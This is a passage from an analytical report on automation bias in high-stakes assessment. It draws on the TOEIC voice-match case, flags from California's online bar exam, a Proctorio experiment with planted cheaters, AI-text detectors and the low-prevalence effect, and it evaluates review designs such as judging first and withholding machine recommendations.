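Nobody knows how often the software and the listeners wrongly matched a recording to another candidate, because ETS had never used voice recognition on this test before and ran neither a pilot nor a control group. It could have estimated the error rate directly by putting recordings of people known to have taken their own test through the same process and measuring the share wrongly matched.

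Two experts tried to estimate it without that information. In 2015, an expert for the National Union of Students suggested that the software might be wrong on 1% to 20% of recordings and the listeners up to 30% of the time, so as many as 2,000 people could have been wrongly accused. That figure seems to come from multiplying the two highest rates, which gives 6% of about 34,000. This assumes that the listeners' mistakes were independent of the software's. The number could be higher if the listeners deferred to the software, or if both confused the same similar voices.

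In 2016, an expert for the Home Office estimated that well under 1% of the accusations were wrong, or fewer than about 350 people. He started from a 2% error rate in a pilot on the TOEFL and reasoned that the listeners, who rejected 42% of the matches, must have removed most of the errors. But if only 2% of the 58,464 matches were wrong, there were about 1,170 errors to find, and the listeners rejected more than 20 times that many matches. Either about 95% of the matches they rejected were correct, or the software did much worse on this test than in the pilot. If the software did worse, the number of innocent people accused depends on how good the listeners were, which neither expert knew. They also didn't know what software ETS had used, and neither heard many of the recordings.

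Cheating was almost certainly widespread. By 2019, courts had convicted 25 people involved in organising it. Of the people with invalid results, 92% had speaking scores that indicated fluent English, while the scores of people whom ETS cleared were spread much like those in similar tests. Because so many people cheated, most accusations were probably right.

But the National Audit Office also found results that stand-ins don't easily explain. About 100 people with invalid results had speaking scores below the level needed to study in Britain, though a fluent stand-in would be expected to score higher. ETS cleared only 93 people with the highest scores, but a comparable test had many more people scoring at that level, so some of the accused may have been fluent. The National Audit Office found no evidence that the Home Office had looked for innocent people among the accused. By March 2019,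 at least 11,356 people with a flag on their record had left the country, 2,468 of them by force, though some may have left for other reasons.

### What the appeals and court rulings settled

By the same date, people with flagged tests had won 3,714 first-tier immigration appeals and lost 5,563. Tribunals allowed many appeals on human rights grounds, for instance because the person had a British child, so the 40% success rate does not mean that 40% of the flags were wrong. The Home Office's *Implementing appeals* (2026), a guide for its caseworkers, makes the same point. The Home Office analysed the first 385 appeals it had lost and found that the person had proved their innocence in 17% of them and the tribunal had found cheating unproven in 57%.

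*Hossain & Ors v The Home Office* (Williams, 2026), a High Court judgment, recounts a series of rulings that moved in the Home Office's favour. In 2016, the Upper Tribunal found "multiple frailties" in the voice evidence but narrowly decided that it was enough to require an answer. The two people appealing gave plausible answers and won. In 2022, after hearing more evidence, the tribunal saw no proper basis for putting the false positive rate above 3%. It held that a voice match was "amply sufficient" proof unless credible evidence contradicted it, and that a bare denial would rarely be enough. It took much the same view in 2024, and the Court of Appeal has told other tribunals to engage with the 2022 ruling.

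If 3% of the invalid results were wrong, about 1,000 innocent people were accused. The legal standard was whether each person had more likely than not cheated. Evidence that is right 97% of the time easily meets that standard, even against those 1,000 people. Many of them would have had little to offer except a denial. Some who obtained their recordings heard a stranger's voice, which could mean that a stand-in had taken the test or that somebody had attached the wrong file to their name. The tribunal considered such mix-ups only a theoretical possibility.

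In June 2026, Williams ruled on three men who were suing the Home Office for damages. Two had won their appeals before 2022, so the Home Office could not accuse them of fraud again in its defence. It had given the third man permission to stay the day before his hearing, so no tribunal had decided whether he cheated, and the Home Office could still accuse him. Williams did not decide whether he cheated either, but she listed the high rate of invalid results at his test centre among the points against him. If ETS had reclassified doubtful results there to fit the local pattern, part of that rate would reflect ETS's assumption about the centre.

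According to Solicitors Journal's *High Court strips fraud insinuations from Home Office defences*, she later ruled that the Home Office must rewrite passages that still hinted the men had committed fraud, an accusation it could no longer make.

### The California bar exam

California's reviewers rejected nearly all of the software's flags. In October 2020, because of the pandemic, the state held its licensing exam for lawyers online. ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations* reports that 8,920 people completed it and 3,190 of them, more than a third, were flagged for review. According to Bloomberg Law's *Calif. Bar Clears Thousands of Exam Takers Flagged for Cheating* (2020), the reasons for the flags ranged from having electronic equipment nearby to gazing off-screen.

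The State Bar then sent 432 people notices of a possible violation. By 8 January 2021 it had upheld 47 of these, with six pending. So at most 53 of the 3,190 flags, or 1.7%, led to a finding against the candidate.

These counts show that reviewers didn't simply approve the software's flags, but they don't show that the review worked well. The State Bar dropped 379 notices after telling the recipients that they might have broken the rules. Erin Joyce, a lawyer for some of the recipients, said that no one had reviewed the flagged files before the notices were sent. The State Bar's spokesperson said that staff had reviewed the flagged videos at the start. If Joyce was right, something other than human judgement cut the list from 3,190 to 432.

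We also can't tell from the counts how many people cheated. The State Bar required "clear and convincing evidence" to uphold a notice, so it may have dropped some notices against people who had cheated. It might also have upheld a notice against a candidate for moving out of the camera's view, which may have broken a rule without helping her answer a question.

New York investigated 13 of its 5,150 online candidates and closed nine of those cases without further action. California sent notices to 4.8% of its candidates, about 19 times New York's rate of investigation. Cheating was probably not 19 times as common in California. Greg Sarab, who runs another exam software company, told the ABA Journal that states set their own rules and interpreted the surveillance reports differently. California may have accused more honest candidates, New York may have ignored more cheaters, or both.

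In California, the software did not flag 5,730 people, and no published figures show how many of them cheated. If 1% of all candidates cheated, that would be 89 people. The 47 people the State Bar found against could include half of those 89 or none of them.

### Tests with known cheaters

Researchers can measure missed cheating only if they know who cheated, and the simplest way to know is to ask some people to cheat. For *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (2021), Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues paid 30 computer science students at the University of Twente in the Netherlands to take a mock exam at home under Proctorio. The software monitors the camera, microphone and keyboard and gives each student a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The researchers asked six students to cheat by technical means of their own choosing, five to act nervously, and the other 19 to behave normally.

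Proctorio rated none of the six cheaters as highly suspicious, a rating that by default requires a score of 60. Staff who didn't know the students' roles then reviewed the recordings. They caught one cheater and wrongly suspected one of the 24 honest students.

The software's scores also influenced how carefully people checked the recordings. Reviewers were to watch a recording in full if it scored above 30, look only at the suspicious moments if it scored 21 to 30, and do a spot check if it scored less. Three of the six cheaters scored 25 or below, so nobody watched their whole recording. The one cheater a reviewer caught scored 48, the highest of the six, and the software had locked her out several times as she tried to switch screens. Reviewers also found complete recordings so boring that they all ended up clicking through the highlights, which is the attention problem Bainbridge described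 in plant operators.

More careful watching would not have caught everyone. Some students ran the exam inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that let them use other programs unseen, and one used a phone and paper notes. Even when Bergmans and colleagues adjusted the software's settings knowing who had cheated, three of the six cheaters ranked outside the most suspicious fifth of students.

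With only six cheaters, the software's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 46%. The cheaters were also unusually skilled and were allowed to plan together. Less technical students might be easier to catch, although an earlier informal test suggested that Proctorio could hardly detect ordinary cheat sheets either. When Motherboard asked about the results, Proctorio's spokesperson pointed to three studies with larger samples, but none was a controlled experiment.

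Other evidence is thin. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024), a review, found little peer-reviewed research on whether remote proctoring detects cheating, and warned that false flags are more likely for some demographic groups. In August 2026, the American body that writes the bar exam tested a different system with 56 volunteers. Dubbert (2026), in *NCBE Completes Its First Remotely Proctored Pilot Test*, reports that the system flagged a staff member who broke the rules on purpose, but one success isn't enough to estimate its detection rate. People reviewed every recording, including those without flags, which gave them a chance to find what the software missed. The organisation says it isn't considering remote delivery of the real exam.

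Proctoring software might still discourage cheating that it can't detect. Most of the Twente students thought it would, and Bergmans and colleagues compare the software to a placebo. Topaz and Bahl cite a study of two online courses in which average exam scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower with webcam proctoring than in earlier terms without it. Less cheating could explain this, but so could the stress of being filmed.

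Some newer software looks for links between candidates, much as ETS did with voices. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for Cheating Ring Detection* (2024) describes a system that uses typing and mouse movements to find tests that the same hired impersonator may have taken. It shows human proctors the suspected test alongside earlier tests with similar patterns. This gives proctors something definite to compare, but if they see only the software's matches, they can't tell how often tests by unrelated candidates look just as similar.

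### Flags on AI-written text

A reviewer can check a video for a phone, but an essay that software has flagged as AI-written often contains nothing that would establish whether AI wrote it. Rereading the essay mainly gives her another impression of its style, which is also what the software based its flag on.

The accuracy of these flags has varied greatly between tests. Topaz and Bahl describe a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, who ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of these essays, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. If ten of 100 people who write like those TOEFL candidates used AI, a detector that caught all ten would also flag about 55 of the other 90, so about 85% of its flags would be wrong.

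Detectors have since improved. In 2026, Van Vlasselaer and colleagues compared four of them on 160 documents of known origin and found few false positives, but still advised against using a detector as the only evidence in a high-stakes decision. Only 40 of the documents were entirely human-written, too few to distinguish a false positive rate of 1% from one of 5%.

These studies tested only the software, so they do not show how often lecturers uphold a false flag, and there seems to be no direct evidence on this from 2025 or 2026. There is some reason for concern, because the Greek teachers left much of a wrong mark uncorrected even with a list of the right answers in front of them, which a lecturer judging a flagged essay does not have. An experiment could measure this by giving lecturers essays of known origin, some flagged correctly, some flagged wrongly and some not flagged.

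A lecturer can also look for evidence beyond the text, as the Brown University economist Roberto Serrano did in spring 2026. Many papers in his take-home midterm contained the same convoluted proof, which ChatGPT also produced when he gave it the question. He made the final an in-person exam, and the average score of the 59 students who finished the course fell from 95.7 to 48.8. Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had used AI on the midterm.

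Topaz and Bahl analysed the published scores. If both exams had measured the same ability, the correlation between students' two scores should have been roughly 0.4 to 0.7, even allowing for nerves and a harder final. It was 0.06, so a student's midterm score barely predicted her final score. Widespread use of AI could explain this, but so could a final that tested very different material.

The scores also don't show which students cheated, if any did. As with the TOEIC test centres, even strong evidence about the group is only weak evidence against any one member. A 47-point fall was no worse than the class average, and an honest student who found the final hard could have had one. To accuse a student fairly, the university would need evidence about her own work, such as how well she can explain her midterm answers in person.

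## Which findings from aviation and medicine apply to licensing and exams?

Most evidence on automation bias comes from studies of people flying simulated aircraft or reading medical images. An examiner's work differs from theirs in how long she has to decide, how often she encounters what she is looking for, and whether she learns of her mistakes. A finding should apply to exams if the conditions that produce it exist there too.

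| | Cockpit alarm | Screening mammogram | Essay mark | Driving test | Cheating flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Seconds or minutes | No fixed limit, as the image stays on screen | Minutes, with rereading | Seconds in the car, longer with a video | Hours or days, with a recording |
| How common is the target? | Real emergencies are very rare | 3 or 4 cancers per 1,000 women | Fails are often common | Fails are often common | Unknown, sometimes rare |
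| Does a true answer exist? | Yes | Yes, from a biopsy or later follow-up | Only what experts agree on | For each fault, yes; for competence, only indirect evidence | Usually, but often nobody can establish it |
| Does the decider learn of errors? | Usually, and soon | Sometimes, months or years later | Only through re-marking or an appeal | Of some false passes, hardly ever of false fails | Of some false accusations, rarely of missed cheating |
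| Who bears the harm? | Crew and passengers | The patient | The candidate, or people who rely on the qualification | The candidate, or other road users | The accused, or honest competitors |
| Can the person assessed adapt to the machine? | Not applicable | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is there an appeal? | No | No, but further tests can correct an error | Usually a re-mark | Sometimes, often only a retest | Usually, but innocence can be hard to prove |

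The cancer rate comes from *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. The paper also points out that older vigilance experiments used signals that soon disappeared, while a mammogram stays in view until the reader moves on. A recorded exam is like a mammogram in this respect. An examiner in the car is closer to a pilot, because a learner's glance in the mirror is over in a second.

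People can change their behaviour to suit the machine only in the three assessment settings. ETS has found that e-rater scored AI-generated essays more highly than human raters did, so a candidate who memorises such text may gain more from e-rater than from a human rater. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) argues that a trick that fools an AI reviewer of scientific papers can work wherever that AI is used, whereas one that fools a human reviewer won't necessarily fool the next. Marking software could therefore become less accurate after an examining body adopts it. An experiment with a fixed set of machine errors can't show how reviewers would cope with that decline.

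### Acting on wrong recommendations

People act on wrong recommendations because, once they have a recommendation, they look for less evidence of their own or give less weight to what they find. Neither tendency is specific to aviation or medicine. An examiner who sees a suggested mark before she reads the essay is in much the same position as a pilot who sees a fire warning, but she has less to check it against, because she has no equivalent of the engine temperature reading that the pilot can consult.

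There is some direct evidence for marking. The Greek teachers left much of a wrong mark uncorrected, although seeing that mark may not fully explain why. There seems to be no direct evidence for driving tests, and there is very little for cheating. *XGuardian* (2026), a paper on detecting cheats in online shooting games, tested whether the software's explanations would mislead people reviewing suspected players. It found no sign of this, but with four reviewers and six cases it could have detected only a very large effect.

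To compare how often reviewers accept software's flags with how often those flags are right, an examining body needs both figures for the same candidates. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), a study from advertising, the two figures came from different batches of AI-made product videos. Five reviewers checked scenes that software had flagged for seeming to show the product wrongly, and they accepted 75% of the flags. In a separate test, people judged scenes without seeing the flags, and only 46% of the flags turned out to be right. The gap may partly reflect a difference between the batches rather than deference to the software. The software flagged 70% of scenes in the reviewers' batch and 47% in the test batch, so the reviewers' batch probably contained more real defects, and a larger share of its flags would have been right.

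The flags also made reviewers' marking more alike. When neither could see the flags, one reviewer marked far fewer scenes as wrong than a colleague did. With the flags visible, he marked 59% of scenes, close to the 64% that other reviewers marked on the same videos. Examining bodies usually welcome greater agreement between examiners, but these reviewers may have agreed more only because they were all following the same software.

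Commission errors therefore very probably occur in assessment whenever the examiner sees the machine's result first, but how often they occur in real exams is unknown.

### Missing what the machine does not report

Omission errors arise because people direct their attention to what the machine has marked. The same happens in assessment when an examiner starts from a list of recorded faults or a proctor sees only flagged recordings, but much less when an examiner must read and mark every essay herself. There is a little direct evidence of this from the mock exam at Twente, where staff skimmed some cheaters' recordings because they had low suspicion scores.

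Rare targets are easier to miss, even without software. Psychologists now call this the prevalence effect, and Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated it in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in their study missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

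This could happen because people become worse at seeing rare targets or because they become more reluctant to report them. Psychologists separate the two by measuring sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from something harmless, and the criterion, which is how much evidence she needs before she reports a target. If H is the share of targets she reports and F is the share of harmless cases she wrongly reports, then

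sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher criterion means more missed targets but also fewer false alarms.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was higher by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because the largest shifts tended to come from small studies and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data.

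Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists at work miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic, at 20% against 27%, though that difference could be due to chance.

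Applying the formulas above to these error rates gives a stricter criterion in the clinic, as expected, but also a lower sensitivity, about 1.4 compared with 1.8 in the laboratory. Differences between the two settings other than the number of cancers may therefore explain part of the gap, although the difference in sensitivity could be due to chance.

The prevalence effect matters more for detecting cheating than for pass/fail marking because examiners usually see many candidates who deserve to fail. In the earlier example, where 100 of 10,000 candidates cheated, a proctor who spot-checks the 8,920 unflagged recordings is looking for only ten cheaters, or about one in 900.

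A particular method of cheating may be rare even where cheating is common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a search game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. A proctor who often catches people with phones could similarly miss the rare candidate who uses a virtual machine.

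Pass/fail decisions could suffer from the prevalence effect too, if the examiner's only job is to catch the software's mistakes. If the software is right 99% of the time, only one file in 100 contains an error for her to find, however many candidates fail. There seems to be no direct test of this.

It is also uncertain whether proctors would become more reluctant to report cheating. Caruso and colleagues found that this shift was about one standard deviation larger when participants learned after every search whether they had been right. Without feedback, people in some classification tasks instead began to include doubtful examples of a category when clear ones became rarer. When people matched unfamiliar faces, a task much like checking an exam candidate's identity, the prevalence effect appeared only with feedback. Proctors seldom learn whether they were right, so laboratory results may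 exaggerate how much cheating they would miss. Proctors who rarely see real cheating might instead start to find ordinary glances off-screen suspicious.

The effect has proved hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including having two people search together and forcing slower responses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms, which in cheating review would mean suspecting honest candidates.

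### Errors that nobody discovers

Many of the cancers a radiologist misses eventually come to light. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations on breast screening, says that cancers diagnosed between screening rounds make up about 15% to 40% of those found in a screened population. After a diagnosis, doctors can go back to the earlier mammogram, and the radiologist can see what she missed, even if it is two years later. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* reports that in some studies up to half of cancers had left visible signs on the earlier mammogram, and that European guidelines recommend regular reviews of this kind.

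A driving examiner has no earlier image of this kind to learn from, and because of selective labels, she cannot tell which of her fails were wrong. If a learner she failed passes a retest a month later, he may have been competent all along or may have practised in between. Any feedback from appeals concerns only her fails, so it could make her too lenient.

Essay marks are a harder problem because an essay has no correct mark that someone could later discover. The best available standard is agreement among experts, who often disagree. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* cites experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which other reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the accepted papers.

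When experts disagree this much, software can give marks similar to theirs without being able to judge quality. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) compared AI and human marks for physics essays. The human marks averaged 66.3, and the AI's averaged 52.4 without guidance. Given a marking scheme and five essays already marked by people, the AI averaged 64.0. The closer average is poor evidence of better marking, because the human markers agreed so little about individual essays and software that gave every essay about 65 would come just as close.

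One reasonable way to define a commission error in essay marking is to compare the final mark with the average from several examiners who worked separately and did not see the machine's mark. If individual examiners typically differ from the consensus by four marks, the average of four examiners has a standard error of two marks. When that average is only one mark above the cut score, nobody can be confident that a machine's fail was wrong. Using 16 examiners would halve the standard error but cost four times as much.

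Whether somebody cheated is normally a matter of fact, like whether an engine is on fire, though sometimes no one can establish it. With AI-written text, the fact itself can be unclear. Topaz and Bahl cite Eaton's argument that writing will normally mix human and AI work, which would make it pointless to look for the boundary between them. An exam rule can still forbid particular kinds of help, but classifying an essay as human or AI doesn't show whether the candidate broke it.

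### Does expertise protect examiners?

In medicine, expertise seemed to protect people better from wrong suggestions than from problems the software left unmarked. It also does not seem to protect them from the prevalence effect. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study had 5 to 30 years of experience, and Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices in the size of the effect.

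A radiologist learns partly from biopsies, which show whether her diagnosis was right, while an examiner with 20 years of experience may have learned mainly to give the marks her colleagues give. That should still help her notice an odd machine mark, because agreement among examiners is also the standard for a correct mark. It would help less against errors that human examiners share with the software, such as overrating fluent essays. A proctor's feedback is even more one-sided. She will have found that many people who looked suspicious were honest, but will rarely have heard about the cheats she missed.

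Direct evidence on whether expertise helps is weak. The experiment with expert essay markers did not show how well they resisted wrong suggestions, and the Greek experiment had no novices to compare the teachers with. An examining body can expect expertise to help examiners resist recommendations that look odd to an expert, but it has little reason to expect expertise to help them notice cheating or driving faults that the software never reports.

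### The five-hundredth case

People check less when they rarely find anything wrong, and examiners handle long runs of similar cases in which most machine results are right. But the student simulator and gauge-watching experiments lasted from about an hour to a few hours, so they provide little evidence about a whole exam season.

Boredom may contribute to the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times each. The T was present in 10% of the displays for some participants and 50% for others. After one in four searches, participants said whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. But participants reported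 their own mind wandering, and someone who sensed that she had made a mistake may have blamed it on distraction. If the finding is right, a reviewer could get worse at catching errors even if her trust in the software never changes.

Wang and Baiocchi explain why a one-session experiment may misstate what examiners do later. They divide the effect of software on decisions into parts. The immediate effect is the change when someone uses it for the first time. The habituation effect is the difference between someone who has used it all along and someone using it for the first time at the same point. Together they make up the effect for an experienced user:

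effect for an experienced user = immediate effect + habituation effect

Suppose marking software raises examiners' accuracy by 4 percentage points on first use, but habituation then lowers it by 6 points by the five-hundredth script. The examiners are now 2 points less accurate than they would have been without the software, but a one-session experiment would have shown a gain of about 4. If examiners instead gradually learn where the software fails, a one-session experiment will underestimate the software's value.

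Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, the difference in performance between people who have just lost the software and people who never had it. A negative value would mean that using the software had made people worse at working without it, which the Polish colonoscopy study tried to detect.

A reviewer's overall accuracy can rise even as she defers more to the software and catches fewer of its errors. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of automation bias, each use makes a reviewer more likely to agree with the software, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose the software is right 90% of the time and her agreement rises from 80% to 90%. Her accuracy improves from 74% to 82% because most of the results she newly accepts are right, but the share of wrong results she catches falls from 20% to 10%.

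Many trials show the recommendation on a random selection of each person's cases. This is efficient, but each participant then gets used to the software less than she would in normal work. In the same model, the long-run error in the estimated effect on accuracy is

−(1 − p) · (2m − 1) · β

where p is the share of cases with a recommendation, m is the software's accuracy, and β is how much constant use raises agreement. If p is 50%, m is 90% and β is 10 percentage points, the trial understates the effect by 4 points.

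These are models and simulations rather than observations of reviewers, so they show what could go wrong with an experiment but not how examiners change. Wang and Baiocchi's model of alert fatigue, in which people rely on software less each time it makes a mistake, also assumes that they learn of each mistake quickly. A proctor might, because many false flags look false as soon as she opens the recording, but an examiner who accepts a wrong essay mark normally would not. The examiner's reliance on the software could therefore keep growing long after a proctor had begun to ignore flags.

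No experiment seems to have followed examiners or proctors for months. The closest direct evidence is that the Twente reviewers got bored during a single mock exam.

### A direct test

A study could combine Evans and colleagues' hidden cases with the kind of trial that Wang and Baiocchi propose. An examining body would randomly assign its examiners to four groups for five months:

| Group | Months 1 to 4 | Month 5 |
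|---|---|---|
| Always | Software | Software |
| Never | No software | No software |
| Starters | No software | Software |
| Stoppers | Software | No software |

In month 5, comparing the Starters with the Never group would measure the immediate effect, and comparing the Always group with the Starters would measure the habituation effect. Comparing the Stoppers with the Never group would measure any change in unaided skill.

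Throughout the study, the body would mix old cases with new names into the examiners' ordinary work. Some would carry seeded errors, which are recommendations known to be wrong and inserted to test whether reviewers catch them. The cases would need to include false passes, false fails, real problems the software failed to report, and enough correct recommendations to measure how often examiners reject correct ones. Examiners without the software would see the same cases with no recommendation. All examiners would have agreed in advance to receive hidden cases, and the computer system would stop the results from reaching anyone, much as the hospital kept its inserted mammograms out of official reports.

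Someone has to establish the right answers first. A panel could mark essays without seeing a machine mark, and the study would use only essays clearly above or below the cut score. For driving tests, independent observers could record the faults and judge the driver's competence. For cheating, volunteers would take an exam after being told to cheat or to behave honestly, as at Twente but in much larger numbers.

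The main results would be the shares of right and wrong recommendations that examiners accept, calculated separately for passes and fails. The system should also log whether an examiner opened the video or scrolled through the whole essay.

If examiners catch about 30% of seeded errors, each group needs roughly 80 seeded errors in month 5 to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points. In a group of 40 examiners, that is two each, which is few enough to hide. The difference between two groups would be accurate only to within about 14 points, and less accurate if some examiners are much more careful than others. Examiners who share an office may also copy each other's habits, in which case the body would have to randomise whole offices and recruit more people.

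If the Always group made more wrong decisions on the seeded errors than the Never group, automation bias would have carried over to real examining. If the Always group also made more wrong decisions than the Starters, habituation would have made the bias worse.

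## How can a review be designed so that the human adds something?

If a study like that showed examiners deferring to their software, the examining body would have to change how examiners review the software's results. Researchers have tested several changes. Some help people catch more wrong recommendations, but they usually also slow the review or lead people to reject more correct recommendations.

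### Judging first

An examiner who records her own decision before she sees the machine's result has at least thought about the case. Researchers call this step a cognitive forcing function, meaning one that interrupts automatic acceptance and makes a person reason. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" as examples from those fields.

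In the best-known test with AI advice, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, but on a quarter of the questions it picked out the wrong ingredient to replace. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

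| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people were more than three times as accurate if the design forced them to think, but still much less accurate than people who had no AI. Across all the questions, the forcing designs made no real difference to accuracy, so they must have lowered it when the AI was right. The averages imply that accuracy on those questions was about 67% with forcing designs, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once.

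That loss is a rough estimate, but it matters more as software improves. If the same rates of gain and loss applied to software that is right 90% of the time, forcing would add about two right answers in every 100 and lose four or five.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forcing designs, so their study provides no evidence that judging first works better than a 30-second wait. The wait takes far less time, adding about 83 hours for 10,000 candidates, while judging first requires a full assessment of every candidate. The forcing designs also seemed to help people more if they enjoy mental effort.

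Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that judging first still leaves the person with the problem of working backwards from the machine's output to see how it could be right. For example, an examiner who has decided on a pass and then sees the machine's "fail" may look for a fault that justifies it.

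An examining body can avoid automation bias by never showing the human reviewer the machine's result. A computer can compare the two decisions, as it did for the GRE check score, and send disagreements to someone else.

### Withholding the recommendation

A less laborious option is to hide the machine's result from the examiner only when it is likely to mislead, for instance when the software's confidence is low or a sensor has failed.

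Suppose software is right on 97% of 800 ordinary files and 62% of 200 difficult ones, or 90% overall. If an examiner accepts 95% of its right results on the difficult files and rejects 30% of its wrong ones, she will reach the right decision on about 141 of them. If she would be right on 80% of those files without help, hiding the software's results raises that number from 141 to 160. If she would be right on only 65%, hiding them lowers it from 141 to 130, because she no longer sees the 124 correct recommendations. The body therefore needs to measure her unaided accuracy on the difficult files, since her average over all files could easily be misleading.

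Withholding also depends on identifying the difficult files. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that software that detects high uncertainty may not hand over to a person unless its designers have built in a way to do so. A rule that refers only low-confidence files to a person would also miss mistakes made with high confidence. If e-rater's confidence was high when it overrated essays from mainland China, such a rule would have let those marks through.

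A review could also show the evidence but withhold the verdict. A driving examiner might see when the car braked hard, without the word "fail". Jovchevski and colleagues report Parasuraman and Manzey's view that automation bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports analysis. They also describe a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using it, 75% shut down that engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

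Holmberg and colleagues describe two designs that go further in this direction. One presents evidence for and against each possible decision without recommending any. The other, called a reflection machine, only asks the person questions about her reasoning. Neither Holmberg and colleagues nor Jovchevski and colleagues, who also favour reflection machines, tested whether they reduce errors. A list of evidence could still cause omission errors, because an examiner may not look for faults that aren't on it.

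### Explaining the recommendation

Software suppliers often offer explanations as a remedy for automation bias. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested them in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). According to the summary in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), people were more willing to accept the AI's help when it came with an explanation, but they were no more accurate. In a choice between two options, this can happen only if people accept more wrong advice as well as more right advice, and the two effects cancel out.

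Explanations help when checking them takes less effort than doing the task, as in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Examining bodies can use this as a test. An examiner can check a three-second clip of a wheel crossing a line much faster than a whole drive, but a paragraph explaining why an essay deserves 57 saves little effort, because the examiner has to read the essay to know whether the paragraph is right.

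Daish and colleagues tested a different kind of explanation, one that tells people how biased the AI is. They asked 48 members of the public to grant or deny parole to people whose later offending was known. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers made the recommendations right exactly half the time and generated the charts at random, so neither could help anyone decide more accurately.

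Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. Participants agreed with the AI 59% of the time without the chart and 57% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The chart lowered the system's usability score from 73 to 65 out of 100.

The chart was claimed to make participants fairer. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for black and for white candidates was 27 percentage points when participants decided alone, 17 with the AI and 11 with the chart. But they made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Participants who were right 60% of the time regardless of the candidate's ethnicity would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points over those numbers of decisions. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the unequal numbers. But chance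 alone would produce nearly the same pattern, so the experiment is weak evidence that the chart made anyone fairer.

Explanations were also an unconvincing safeguard in the hospital experiment with deliberately biased models. An examining body should give reviewers the evidence behind a machine's result when they can check that evidence quickly, but it shouldn't count an explanation as a safeguard.

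### Training and a second person

Skitka and her colleagues tested training, on-screen reminders and a second crew member in one experiment with 144 students, 48 flying alone and 96 in pairs. The simulated flights were the same as in their earlier experiment, and the aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

One group learned in training that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map. A second group learned that they must check them. A third also had to check, and learned about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes. On average, the three groups followed 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of the six wrong instructions. Only the third group did significantly better than the others, so explaining the bias to people seems to work better than only requiring them to check. Showing half the crews the word "Verify" with every instruction made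 no difference.

Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and the training made no significant difference to these omission errors. Being told to check every instruction doesn't help much when no instruction appears.

This fits the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, where people checked more after being warned that the system could be wrong. Training also takes little time, since a short briefing was enough in the student experiment. But the third group still followed 43% of the wrong instructions within minutes of hearing the warning, and nobody tested them a month later.

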